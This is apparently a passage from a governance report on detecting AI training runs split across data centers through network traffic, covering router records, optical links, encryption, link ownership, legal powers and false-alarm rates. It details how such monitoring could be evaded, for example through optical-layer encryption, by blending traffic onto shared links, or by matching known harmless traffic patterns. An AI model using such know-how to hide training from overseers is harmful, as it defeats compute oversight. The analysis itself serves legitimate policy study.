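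The observer can measure the total traffic just as accurately when the run splits it over many connections. With 500 connections between the sites, each gets about 100 samples per step, so the estimate for any one connection is off by about 10 percent. But the observer can add up all flows between the two sites' address ranges, which recovers the accuracy of the unsplit estimate.

Reinforcement learning sends little traffic, but even a compressed weight update of 20 GB, a hundredth of the size of the full model, would produce about 490 samples. An observer could find the update in the records but would have difficulty distinguishing it from a backup or software download of the same size.

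Random sampling favors large flows, which security teams consider a flaw because attacks often hide in small ones. The system of Papastergiou and colleagues instead keeps all traffic to rarely contacted addresses and thins out heavy flows and traffic to popular destinations, for example by keeping only the first few packets of a flow. On a university's 100 Gbps connection, it discarded up to 84 percent of the traffic. If the operator of a border router filtered its records this way, much of the evidence of a training run could be lost, and an overseer would have to fall back on the port counters.

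A training connection can stay open for weeks, so routers split its flow into a series of records, each of which gives only an average over its period. Sampled packets give finer timing if the network stores each one with its timestamp. When the reference run sends its gradients during the 13-second backward pass, a 1-in-10,000 sampler picks about 3,700 packets per second, then almost none for 7 seconds. This pattern would be easy to see in the stored samples, though five-minute averages would hide it.

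### Records from carriers and exchange points

Carriers and exchange points keep the same kinds of records, and researchers have obtained very large sets of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of attacks on websites, used 834 billion flow records that one exchange point collected in about three months, along with records from two carriers. The exchange point's data contained replacement addresses instead of the real ones. An observer with such data might notice two endpoints exchanging an unusual amount of traffic, but would not know whose they were.

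The larger carrier's records covered only traffic entering through its border routers and left out traffic from its own customers. If both sites of a split run were customers of that carrier, their exchanges would not appear in the records. The records also covered only one direction, so an observer could not use them to check whether the traffic was symmetric.

Some traffic figures are available without special access. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) collected public traffic statistics for 472 exchange points, which account for 87 percent of the port capacity of exchange points in the main public directory. But each figure is the total for an exchange point, or for several under the same management. A new flow of 800 Gbps might cause a visible jump at a small exchange point, but the total would not show where the flow came from. A company with its own fiber between sites can also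 bypass exchange points.

### The fiber and the optical equipment

An optical channel usually transmits at full rate all the time. The receiver has to stay in step with the incoming bits, so the transmitter sends filler when there is no data. An observer who clips a detector to the cable therefore usually can't tell from the fiber's brightness how much data it is carrying.

Ethernet, the technology on most router ports, already works like this. The standard requires Gigabit Ethernet to repeat an idle signal whenever there is no data, according to Intel's *L- and H-Tile Transceiver PHY User Guide* (2025). At 40 and 100 Gbps, the transmitter fills any gap between packets with idle characters, according to Intel's *Low Latency 40- and 100-Gbps Ethernet MAC and PHY MegaCore Function* (2017). *A Survey of Green Networking Research* (2010) adds that an Ethernet link uses about the same energy whether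 it is busy or not, so the network equipment's electricity use would not reveal a training run either. The survey also discusses proposals to switch links off or slow them down in quiet periods, which would make the light depend partly on the load.

The standards for long-distance transport have the same property. G.709, a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), defines the frames in which carriers send data over an optical channel. ITU's *5G Basics* reproduces a method for packet traffic in which the equipment inserts idle frames until the stream exactly fills the available capacity. The equipment then scrambles the stream by combining it with a fixed pattern that breaks up long runs of identical bits. Microchip's *Guide to Optical Transport Networks* (2026) describes a further scrambler that runs continuously over the whole frame. A light meter therefore gives about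 the same reading whether the link is carrying data or filler.

The industry group OIF has a specification, 800ZR, for direct links between data centers that carry 800 Gbps on a single wavelength over 80 to 120 kilometers. The distance between WhiteFiber's two sites is within that range. An 800ZR module always forms its frame, even if some of the router ports feeding it are unused, and the specification does not allow it to remove idle signals to save capacity.

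An observer can learn from the light which wavelengths are in use, and therefore roughly how much capacity the operator has installed. That capacity is a very loose upper limit on the traffic. At 800 Gbps per wavelength, WhiteFiber's 136 Tbps would take 170 wavelengths in each direction, while the reference run's average traffic would fit on one.

Someone who diverts part of the light and decodes it can measure much more. The scrambling pattern is public, so a suitable receiver can recover the frames, discard the filler and count the packets. This requires a receiver for every wavelength. On longer routes, it may also require equipment from the right manufacturer, because vendors have used their own error-correction codes there, according to Microchip. Diverting light also weakens the signal at the far end, which the operator may notice.

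A carrier that leases out a whole optical channel knows the channel's capacity, but not how much traffic it carries unless the carrier also counts packets where the customer's signal enters. This is because its switching equipment handles the channel as a constant stream without reading its contents. The carrier does know the endpoints, because a field in the G.709 frame identifies the channel's source and destination. The equipment can also measure the round-trip delay, from which the carrier can estimate the length of the route.

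### What encryption hides

Encryption makes the content unreadable, but *RFC 9347* (Hopps) points out that the size and timing of the traffic can still expose information. How much remains visible depends on the layer at which the operator encrypts.

IPsec encrypts whole internet packets, usually between a gateway at each site. It hides the port numbers and the addresses of individual chips, and adds a new header with the addresses of the two gateways. The number, size and timing of packets between the gateways can still be measured at every router along the path. Thousands of connections between chips merge into a few large flows, which hides how the run works internally but makes the total traffic easier to measure.

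MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two directly connected devices, such as two border routers at either end of a fiber. Juniper's line cards offer it on every port, according to Shokarev. Someone who decodes the light between the routers sees the Ethernet addresses of the two devices, the length of each frame and the gaps between frames, but not the IP addresses inside. The routers handle the packets unencrypted, so MACsec doesn't affect their flow records. Both methods add a few dozen bytes to each packet, which hardly changes the traffic volume.

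Optical-layer encryption hides the most from someone observing the fiber. It encrypts the payload of the optical frame, including the filler sent when there is no data, so the observer sees the same constant stream of unreadable bits at any load. This hides both the volume and timing of traffic without using extra bandwidth. It doesn't affect the border router's counters, which count packets before the optical equipment encrypts them.

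On an unencrypted link, the packet headers also indicate the kind of traffic. AI clusters often use remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes data directly into another machine's memory. Over Ethernet, these packets normally have destination port 4791. Juniper's test used this port number, and a byte that marks write operations, to pick out the GPUs' packets. An exchange point that keeps the first 128 bytes of its samples could do the same. Storage systems also use remote memory access, so the port number doesn't prove that the traffic comes from training, but little other traffic between distant data centers has it. IPsec hides the port number along the whole encrypted route, while MACsec hides it only from someone tapping the fiber.

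Standards also exist for hiding traffic volume from every observer along the route. One is the constant-rate tunnel that Hopps describes, but it uses its full bandwidth even when there is nothing to send.

### The observation points compared

Unless a row mentions encryption, the table assumes an unencrypted link.

| Observation point | Volume | Timing | Endpoints | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
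| Operator's servers and switches | Every message | Microseconds to milliseconds | Individual chips | Readable |
| Border router, port counters | Exact total per port and direction | Usually five-minute averages | None, except on a dedicated link | None |
| Border router, flow records | Within about 1 percent for a 2 TB exchange | Average over each record's period | Addresses and port numbers | None |
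| Carrier's or exchange point's router | Same as border router, if the traffic passes through it | Same as border router, or finer with stored samples | Addresses and port numbers; only gateways with IPsec | Headers at most in usual records |
| Carrier's optical equipment | Usually only capacity | Usually none | Ends of the optical channel | Not normally examined |
| Fiber, light level | None; wavelengths in use indicate capacity | None | Only the cable's route | None |
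| Fiber, decoded signal | Every packet | Every packet | Addresses and port numbers | Readable |
| Fiber, decoded signal with MACsec | Every frame | Every frame | The two connected devices | Hidden |
| Fiber, decoded signal with optical-layer encryption | Only capacity | None | At most the ends of the optical channel | Hidden |

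## Who owns the links and who can order access to them

The best places to measure a run's traffic are the border routers at each site and the fiber between sites. These usually belong to the developer or a carrier it hires, so an overseer needs the owner's cooperation, a legal order or a secret tap. How much a carrier could hand over depends on the developer's type of connection.

### From internet service to private fiber

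Ordinary internet service exposes the most information about traffic, because the provider's routers handle every packet and can keep flow records. If the two sites have different providers, other networks see the traffic too. But ordinary service is far too slow for a synchronized frontier run. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbps business connection could, in one second, send the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters. At that speed, each 2 TB exchange in the reference run would take about 27 minutes, and the run has a new one ready to send every 20 seconds.

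A developer can instead lease a wavelength. The carrier owns the fiber, operates the optical equipment at both ends and sells the customer one channel of fixed capacity, such as 400 or 800 Gbps. The carrier knows the channel's endpoints, but usually not how much traffic it carries.

With dark fiber, the carrier has almost no role in running the link. The customer installs its own equipment and so controls the capacity, the protocols and any later expansion, according to IT之家's *英伟达被曝大规模收购美国暗光纤，潜在带宽达7.6Pb/s* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. The carrier's records show the route, the number of strands and the date of the lease, but not how many wavelengths the customer has lit or what traffic they carry. The carrier still has physical access to the fiber, because long routes need amplifiers, typically every 80 to 100 kilometers, and these often stand in the carrier's huts.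 Someone could install a tap there, but a carrier has no business reason to do so.

The largest cloud companies connect their data centers over private backbones, which combine fiber they own with dark fiber on long leases and use the companies' own routers. Every port counter and flow record on such a backbone belongs to the company, so an outsider who wants to know the load on a link has to ask the company.

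Subsea cables work much like dark fiber. One company or a small group pays for the cable, and each owner usually gets its own fiber pairs and attaches its own equipment to them on land. The operator of the landing station may therefore know little about the traffic. But cables come ashore at only a few well-known places, so they are easier to find and tap than fiber under a highway.

Capacity also limits which training runs a developer could split across an ocean. Epoch AI puts the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, at 200 Tbps. The reference run would use 0.4 percent of that. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run would average 220 Tbps on each link, so it would not fit even if it had the whole cable to itself and spread its traffic evenly.

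### Why exchange points miss most of it

A company's own sites belong to a single network, so traffic between them doesn't need to pass through an exchange point. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two large AI data centers, one in each place, connected directly by fiber that the company reserves for its AI network. A packet sent from Wisconsin to a chip in Atlanta therefore passes only through Microsoft's routers.

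If a developer split a run between two cloud providers, the traffic would have to cross from one network to the other. It might still bypass the shared switches at an internet exchange point, because large networks that trade a lot of traffic often connect their routers with a private cable, sometimes in the same building as the exchange. The two providers would see the traffic in their own records, but it would not appear in the exchange's published totals.

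There is some indirect evidence of how little training traffic reaches the public internet. Lumen, a large US carrier, told investors in November 2026 that AI was still a small percentage of the traffic on its public backbone, although it had grown by more than 1,000 percent since April. Narcisi (2026), in *Lumen CEO*, reports that the chief executive took the growth as a sign of companies starting to use AI models, rather than of training. Meanwhile, Lumen has signed contracts worth over $13.5 billion for private connections, where training traffic is more likely to be. (The company didn't explain how it identifies AI traffic, so the percentage is only a rough guide.)

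Monitoring exchange points would therefore mainly catch the small decentralized projects, whose participants have different internet providers.

### Who has the fiber

In the United States, a few cloud companies control the private networks that matter most for AI, and a few carriers supply much of the fiber. Microsoft's announcements are the most detailed. *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added over 120,000 miles of fiber in one year, and its article about Wisconsin and Atlanta says this increased its total by more than 25 percent.

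These numbers do not measure how much Microsoft dug. According to the second article, some of the cables were new, and others were ones the company had bought years earlier and repurposed. The industry also usually counts "fiber miles" strand by strand. With 288-strand cable, the size Epoch AI assumes, 120,000 fiber miles would need only about 420 miles of trench.

Amazon, Google and Meta also depend on carriers for part of their networks. Verizon is building new long-distance routes between Amazon's data centers, according to the IEEE ComSoc blog post *Verizon to build new, long-haul, high-capacity fiber pathways*, which says Amazon also uses Lumen, Zayo and AT&T. Google agreed in 2026 to connect data centers over Verizon's dark fiber, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers*. Verizon's chief executive valued the deal at "well in excess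 of a billion dollars". Lumen's customers include Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen launches Multi-Cloud Gateway (MCGW) and expands metro fiber network* (2026) links the Amazon and Meta contracts to AI training.

NVIDIA is now moving into fiber too, working with Zayo on more than 8,000 miles of new long-distance fiber, including six new routes (Mitchell, 2026, *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure*). Two groups of stock analysts also believe that NVIDIA is quietly buying dark fiber across the US. *英伟达的「地下」战役* (赵), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives their estimate of $5 billion to $10 billion over three years and suggests that NVIDIA could lease the network to smaller cloud companies that don't have one. IT之家 notes that NVIDIA has not publicly confirmed what the project is for.

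Cloud companies control most of the new transoceanic cables, as 钛媒体's *英伟达百亿扫货暗光纤，AI算力之战从硅片烧到管线* (2026) mentions in passing. Meta, for example, announced in 2025 that it would build its own cable, Project Waterworth, which would be more than 50,000 kilometers long.

The Chinese state controls most of the country's long-distance links through China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, the state-owned companies that run the national backbones. Chinese regulations treat leasing out fiber as a basic telecom service, and a company that offers basic services must be at least 51 percent state-owned. A Chinese AI developer connecting distant sites will therefore normally have a state-controlled supplier.

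The government also plans where computing happens. A 2022 program, usually translated as "East Data, West Computing", names eight hub regions and aims to move work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheaper power. A follow-up plan in late 2023 called for a national computing network, with delays of 20 milliseconds between hubs in demonstration areas by the end of 2025. NVIDIA's training run between Chicago and Ashburn worked well with a round trip of 21 milliseconds, so such a network might be fast enough for synchronized training if it also had the bandwidth. But the plan covers every kind of computing, so a fast link between two hubs is weak evidence that anyone is training a model across them.

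### Construction and leasing as a slower signal

An overseer who cannot measure the traffic could still watch for the links, which might form a large network. Epoch AI has designed a 10-gigawatt training run that would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training. Its 23 sites would form a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber, mostly underground along major highways, with 120 fiber pairs needed between neighboring sites.

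Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. About $290 million of that is for installation, at $53,000 per kilometer, and materials, at $6,700 per kilometer. Switches for the 23 sites account for the other $120 million. Building the data centers would cost $90 billion, and the server racks another $150 billion.

The network estimate looks too low because it omits the optical modules that turn data into light. With 64 channels on each fiber pair, every link has 7,680 channels, and each channel needs a module at both ends, so the ring needs about 350,000 modules. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion. That is several times the cost of the rest of the network but only 4 percent of the cost of building the data centers, so Epoch AI is still right that the price of the network would not stop anyone who could afford the run.

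The article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that a network of data centers built for split training would be hard to hide. Even if each data center were small enough to escape notice, the developer would need huge amounts of fiber to connect them, and the construction would be easy to track. The article also cites research that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even a split one, so a government would have few companies to watch.

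Carriers' reports on their own projects support this for large new routes. Telecompaper's *Zayo extends long-term fibre-optic cable supply contract with Corning* quotes a Zayo executive as saying that long-distance construction takes "years of planning, permitting and materials". Such a project leaves a record of permits, rights of way and cable orders. Epoch AI likewise expects permits for construction across state lines to be complicated, even though the fiber is cheap.

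Leases leave fewer traces, but the largest still become public. Verizon and Lumen disclosed their contracts to investors because the sums are large enough to affect the companies' value. 钛媒体 notes that analysts inferred NVIDIA's purchases largely from supply-chain signals. If the analysts' reports are right, outsiders noticed a multibillion-dollar fiber program that NVIDIA had never announced, though they had to guess its purpose.

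This argument has a weakness, since many runs need no construction. The reference run would cross California's threshold, yet its average traffic fits on one 800 Gbps wavelength. Its developer could lease two wavelengths for some headroom without any digging. Reinforcement learning needs even less bandwidth when one site does the training and the others only generate samples. Transformer itself warns that a shift to reinforcement learning could remove the need for big fiber projects, although Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tells the publication that this is highly uncertain. Low-communication training further reduces the bandwidth needed.

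Even the 10-gigawatt run might be able to use existing fiber. Epoch AI sized the links for a developer who doesn't overlap communication with computation at all. A pair of fibers with 64 channels carries 51.2 Tbps, so five pairs could handle the average load of 220 Tbps if the developer spread the exchange evenly over the whole step. No developer will spread it perfectly, but the requirement would still fall far below 120 pairs. The analysts who follow NVIDIA think it may be acquiring about 100 pairs per route in cables already in the ground.

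Leased fiber also takes time to set up. According to 赵, dark fiber usually takes 18 to 36 months to bring into service. A wavelength on a carrier's existing route takes much less time, and a company with a private backbone may only have to reassign capacity it already has.

New fiber is also a poor sign of what its owner intends. Mitchell's article describes routes that will connect training sites, data centers that serve users, and points where networks meet. With so much construction under way, one more cable between two AI sites is not suspicious. Records of leases and routes do not show when a run has started, so they are more useful for deciding where to look. An overseer can learn from them which sites a developer could combine and roughly how much capacity it has between them, often years before a run begins.

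### What governments can demand

US law gives investigators several ways to obtain traffic metadata, but only if they suspect a crime. Under the pen register statute, a court can order the collection of "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", but not content. A prosecutor only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The statute's definition doesn't mention traffic volume. Packet headers contain the length of each packet, but it is unclear from the text whether length counts as routing information.

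A subpoena for the developer's own port-counter readings would avoid that question, because the readings are ordinary business records and it makes no difference whether the link is private. But no federal law makes it a crime to train a large model or to keep quiet about it, and California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties. An order to intercept content would be even harder to get, since it requires probable cause that someone is committing one of a list of serious crimes.

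Carriers may also have no equipment in place to collect the data. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks, but it exempts equipment and services that carry traffic for private networks. If a court ordered a carrier to measure the load on a customer's dark fiber, the carrier might first have to install a tap.

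The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is aimed at foreign powers, their agents and foreigners abroad, so it is of little use against an American company that trains a model in the United States. To collect intelligence outside the country, US agencies also rely on Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, which does not require a court's approval for foreign targets.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and AI training runs above 10^26 operations. It defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, so a developer with two linked sites would have counted them separately. The order did not require companies to report traffic between sites. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

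Cable licensing covers only links that cross the border, so it would not help detect a training run split between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Anyone who lands a cable in the United States from another country needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission. Operators report their cables' capacity every year, but not the traffic. Security agencies review license applications and can ask for conditions, which could include traffic reports for new licenses.

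The European Union has the most direct power over developers. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the company learns that it will. It must also document the compute and the training time. The Commission can request any further information it needs to assess compliance. Since August 2026, it can fine a company that refuses or gives false answers up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

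The Act does not mention network traffic. If the Commission doubted a developer's account of its compute, it could plausibly argue that it needed the traffic totals between the developer's sites. It would have to ask the developer for them, because this power does not extend to carriers or to a cloud company that only rents out the chips. The Commission's position is also weaker during a training run, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer that never offers the model in Europe may have no obligations to the Commission.

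European telecom law treats volume as metadata more clearly than US law does. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lists the size of a communication among the traffic data that authorities can order a service provider in another member state to produce. They can do this only in criminal proceedings, usually for offenses with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers companies that provide services to others, so a developer's traffic between its own sites, over its own equipment, probably falls outside it.

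China's laws give the government the broadest access to network links inside its own country. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies protect national security and investigate crimes. It defines operators to include anyone who owns or manages a network, which seems to include the owner of a private link between two data centers. The National Intelligence Law also places a general duty on organizations to cooperate with intelligence work. Neither law specifically mentions traffic volumes, but unlike US wiretapping law, neither has a gap for private networks.

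None of these powers gives a government access to another country's domestic links. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. A treaty partner that suspected a hidden run between two Chinese hubs, or between two American states, would have to get the other government's consent or rely on its own intelligence services.

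### The taps on Google and Yahoo

Intelligence services have tapped links between data centers. In October 2013, *The Washington Post* reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Tico Times' reprint of the story, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), describes a project called MUSCULAR, in which the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied entire data flows from the fiber between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. The interception points were not identified in the documents. In one 30-day period, the project sent back about 181 million records, which included who had emailed whom as well as text, audio and video.

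The NSA already had a court-approved program, PRISM, for getting data from these companies, according to PBS's *Snowden documents reveal that the NSA tapped Google and Yahoo data centers*. MUSCULAR collected data abroad, but the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) reports that it almost certainly picked up Americans' email. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) quotes Google's chief legal officer as saying the company was "outraged" at the interception of data from its "private fiber networks".

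A company's ownership of a link doesn't keep a capable intelligence service out. This is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for detecting training runs. The agencies wanted messages, which they could pick out of the flow, whereas an overseer would have to decode every wavelength to get a reliable total for the whole link. MUSCULAR also operated abroad, while both ends of a large American run would probably be in the United States, where the agencies face much stricter rules.

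The disclosure also made later taps less useful. Google responded that it was continuing to extend encryption to more of its services and links, according to TechRadar's *NSA reportedly broke into Google, Yahoo data center links to collect info*. Yahoo announced the following spring that it had encrypted all traffic between its data centers. Microsoft now encrypts traffic between Azure data centers with MACsec, which still lets a tap measure the volume of traffic. Amazon says it encrypts at the physical layer. If this means it encrypts the optical frame, a tap would not reveal the volume either.

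A government that used a secret tap to detect training would take the same risk. If the developer found out, it could switch to optical-layer encryption, and the government would lose the signal on that link for good.

### What it would cost in privacy

If a link carries only gradients, an overseer can learn almost nothing about any person from the total number of bytes on it, so its port counters would be among the least intrusive records a government could ask for. The privacy objection is much stronger when the link also carries email, files and chatbot conversations, as many links between cloud data centers do. To separate training from this other traffic, an overseer would want flow records, and these show which addresses communicate with each other and when.

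A tap is worse for privacy, because counting the packets on a fiber requires handling all the data on it. Encryption protects much of the content, but the public would have to trust the agency to keep only the counts. MUSCULAR is a reason to doubt such assurances, because its records included message content and neither Google nor Yahoo had agreed to the collection.

EU case law would limit a broad monitoring program. Since 2014, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that made telecom companies routinely keep everyone's traffic data. It allows such blanket retention only for a limited time and only against a serious threat to national security. A government could argue that an illegal training run is such a threat, but it would have to show that the threat was genuine and either present or foreseeable. Continuously monitoring all networks in case someone trains a model would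 probably fail that test.

Companies have their own reasons to object, because a competitor could use traffic totals to learn when a developer started a large run, how often it trains and which sites it depends on. Foreign intelligence services would also try to steal any central collection of these records, since it would map critical infrastructure.

An overseer could avoid most of these problems by requesting only hourly totals, and only for dedicated links between very large AI sites. But narrower requests are easier to evade. A developer could move its training traffic onto a link that also carries customers' traffic, where hourly totals are much less informative. The overseer would then have to request more intrusive records or go without an answer.

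## What traffic records could and could not prove

An overseer with traffic records for a link between two sites might want to show that the sites are working together, that the work is training, that it is a single run, that the run exceeds a compute threshold, and that it breaks a rule. Each claim is harder to support than the one before. Good records can come close to proving the first but help little with the last.

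### Two sites working together

A large volume of traffic alone doesn't show that two sites depend on each other. Simultaneous slowdowns are better evidence, because in synchronized training a fault at either site should slow the traffic in both directions.

Hardware fails often in large training runs. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 63,000 H100s of the reference run would have about 30 failures a day. Newer network protocols let a run continue through many of these, but an observer would probably still see dozens of interruptions over several weeks. If traffic slows in both directions at once each time while the link keeps working, the sites are almost certainly cooperating. The observer has to check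 the link because a damaged fiber interrupts every kind of traffic.

Cooperating sites may still be doing something other than AI. For example, some databases confirm a transaction only after a second site has stored it, so a fault at either site holds up both.

### Traffic that looks similar

Data centers send each other large amounts of data for many reasons. Storage systems copy new files to a second site in case of a fire at the first, companies run nightly backups, and AI developers send finished models to the sites that serve users.

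Copies of finished models are the easiest to rule out. A model with 10^12 parameters takes up 2 TB, as much as one gradient in the reference run, but it is sent in one direction and only when there is a new version. Sending one copy a week averages less than 0.03 Gbps.

Backups also travel mostly one way, on a schedule of hours or days. To match the reference run, a company would have to back up 8.6 petabytes (8,600 TB) of new data every day. Storage replication at the largest cloud companies might reach that volume, and it flows both ways if each site keeps copies for the other. But replication traffic depends on user activity, so it rises and falls over the day, and the volumes in the two directions would match only by chance.

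A training run at one site can produce misleading traffic to another. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the backend network, which carries the exchanges between chips, from a frontend network that connects the cluster to storage and carries training data, logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the run's state). With common settings, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the reference run. If the developer stored one at a second site every half hour, the link between the sites would carry an average of about 60 Gbps. An observer who recognized the checkpoints would have good evidence of training at the first site, but no evidence that the second site was taking part.

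Gradient exchange is more regular than all of these. Manya Ghobadi, a network researcher at MIT, calls the traffic of a months-long training job "beautifully predictable and periodic" in an interview for *Revolutionizing Datacenter Networks via Reconfigurable Topologies* (2025). *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) reports that a single communication phase can last for seconds, which is long enough for a fairly simple monitor to catch. An observer would look for nearly equal volumes in both directions, the same volume in every cycle, a cycle of seconds or minutes, and no difference between day and night for weeks. Few kinds of traffic have all of these features, though many have one.

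Some jobs other than training could have all of these traits. A physics simulation split between two supercomputers exchanges data after every time step. Engineers testing a new link may fill it with all-reduces even when no model is training, as Juniper did with its 50-kilometer spool.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, had the same difficulty with electricity meters. Their method looks for the regular rise and fall in a data center's power use as its chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. They warn that such a cycle doesn't prove training, because other repetitive programs, bulk jobs that run a finished model on many inputs, and the chips' own power controllers can also cause one. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An overseer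 could keep a similar list for each network link. The list would have to stay secret, since an operator who knew it could make a training run's traffic match an entry.

### Recognizing training in flow records

The best evidence that flow records can reveal the structure of a training job comes from inside a data center. *LLMPrism* describes a system that researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built for a platform where customers rent GPUs to train language models. The platform's engineers can't see how customers have set up their jobs, so the system infers this from the source, destination, start time, duration and size of each flow.

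It first puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that use exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the jobs with the internal teams that ran them.

Next, the system looks for changes in the gaps between flows, which show where one training step ends and the next begins. Within a step, two GPUs that use pipeline parallelism send each other flows of a single size, whereas data parallelism produces flows of several sizes. This rule alone classified 96 percent of GPU pairs correctly from one minute of records. The system then corrects its mistakes by using the fact that if GPU A shares a data-parallel group with B, and B with C, then A and C must be in the same group. With this correction, it classified every pair correctly in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. In another test, its timeline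 of a job was within 0.3 percent of the training program's log.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that an overseer could detect training. The platform exists for training, so the system never has to distinguish training from other work. It treats any GPUs that communicate as part of a training job, and would probably do the same with a chatbot service spread over several servers. It also has the address of every GPU and a map of the servers.

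On a wide-area link, encryption between gateways would hide the GPUs' addresses. Even without encryption, the same grouping method would find thousands of small groups instead of one job, because each GPU exchanges gradients only with its counterparts at the other site. An analyst would have to connect the groups by matching the timing of their traffic.

No one appears to have identified a training run from real traffic on a wide-area link in a published field test, so the detection and false-alarm rates of such a method are unknown.

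### One run or several

Even if an overseer is confident that two sites are training something, 800 Gbps of traffic could come from training one model with 10^12 parameters or two models half that size. The difference matters because compute thresholds apply to each model separately.

Port counters alone cannot prove that a training run is split across data centers. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, compared the switches' byte counts with the jobs that were running but could not attribute the counts to single jobs. During one of the jobs studied, a smaller job on six machines inflated the total. Another job used two parts of the cluster, and the researchers had counts for only one. An overseer who can measure just one of several links between two sites would also have an incomplete count.

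Finely timed records would help more. Two independent runs are unlikely to have exactly the same step time, so the traffic would contain two rhythms, and a fault in one run would leave the other unaffected.

It is harder to tell whether traffic before and after a long pause belongs to the same run. A developer might resume from a checkpoint after a week or start a new model with the same design, and both would look the same on the link. An overseer needs the developer's logs or the saved parameters to distinguish them. Scher and Thiergart add that workloads from apparently unrelated cloud customers may belong to a single actor, who could run parts of the work one after another as well as at the same time.

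### How many alarms would be false

False alarms are a serious problem for any test that searches many links for a few runs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 pairs of sites, about as many as 140 sites can form, and 10 of the pairs are conducting split runs. The regulator's test detects 90 percent of split runs and gives a false alarm for 1 percent of the other pairs. Then

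true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 8 percent of the alarms are real, and one run escapes.

The false alarm rate may also be higher than 1 percent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings from the chips, which should be much more informative than traffic between sites. The classifier still wrongly labeled 3 percent of other work as training. In the example above, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms.

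The regulator could watch for longer before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues combine the results of many five-minute observations, which in their simulations reduced false alarms to between one and two per thousand data centers per day. At a rate of one in a thousand, the regulator would get 10 false alarms instead of 100. But longer observation removes only random errors, so a job that looks like training every day will still look like training after a month.

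Searching fewer pairs would probably help more. Suppose records of chip purchases and fiber leases narrow the list to 200 pairs, and all 10 split runs are among them. The same test would then give 9 true alarms and 2 false ones.

A second test also helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 8 of the 10 runs and only one pair of data centers not sharing a run would trigger both. Traffic and power tests are not fully independent, however, because a physics simulation with a regular cycle could trigger both.

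### Why traffic does not fix the training compute

The training compute of a language model is approximately

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens per step × steps

The active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token, which in a dense model means all of them. An observer can estimate the number of steps from the rhythm of the traffic and the length of the run, and the model's size from the volume of each exchange. But the number of tokens per step doesn't affect the volume, because it doesn't change the size of the gradient.

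Suppose an observer sees each site send 2 TB every 20 seconds for 90 days. That makes 388,800 steps. At 2 bytes per number, the model has 10^12 parameters. The table shows four runs that would produce this traffic. In the two mixture-of-experts models, one parameter in 18 is active, as in Epoch AI's example of a future run. The last column gives the number of H100s each run would need at 30 percent of peak speed.

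| Model | Tokens per step | Training compute | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 million | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 64,000 |
| Dense | 16 million | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 16,000 |
| Mixture of experts | 64 million | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,600 |
| Mixture of experts | 16 million | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 |

The largest run used 72 times as much compute as the smallest. The largest exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the second-largest exceeds only the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the two mixture-of-experts runs are below both. These figures are also uncertain because they assume that the developer used 2 bytes for each number in the gradient. If the developer used 1 byte, the same traffic would come from a model twice as large, and all the compute figures would double. With 4 bytes, they would halve.

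An overseer can narrow the range a little, because very large batches waste compute. In a model that Kimpson and colleagues take from earlier research, a step on a batch of size B makes

B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress that a step on unlimited data would make. B_noise is a constant that depends on how much the gradients from different examples disagree. Once B is far above B_noise, doubling the batch doubles the cost of a step but hardly improves it. A developer who wants to save money will avoid such batches. But an outsider doesn't know B_noise, which varies between models and usually grows during training, so this gives only a plausible range.

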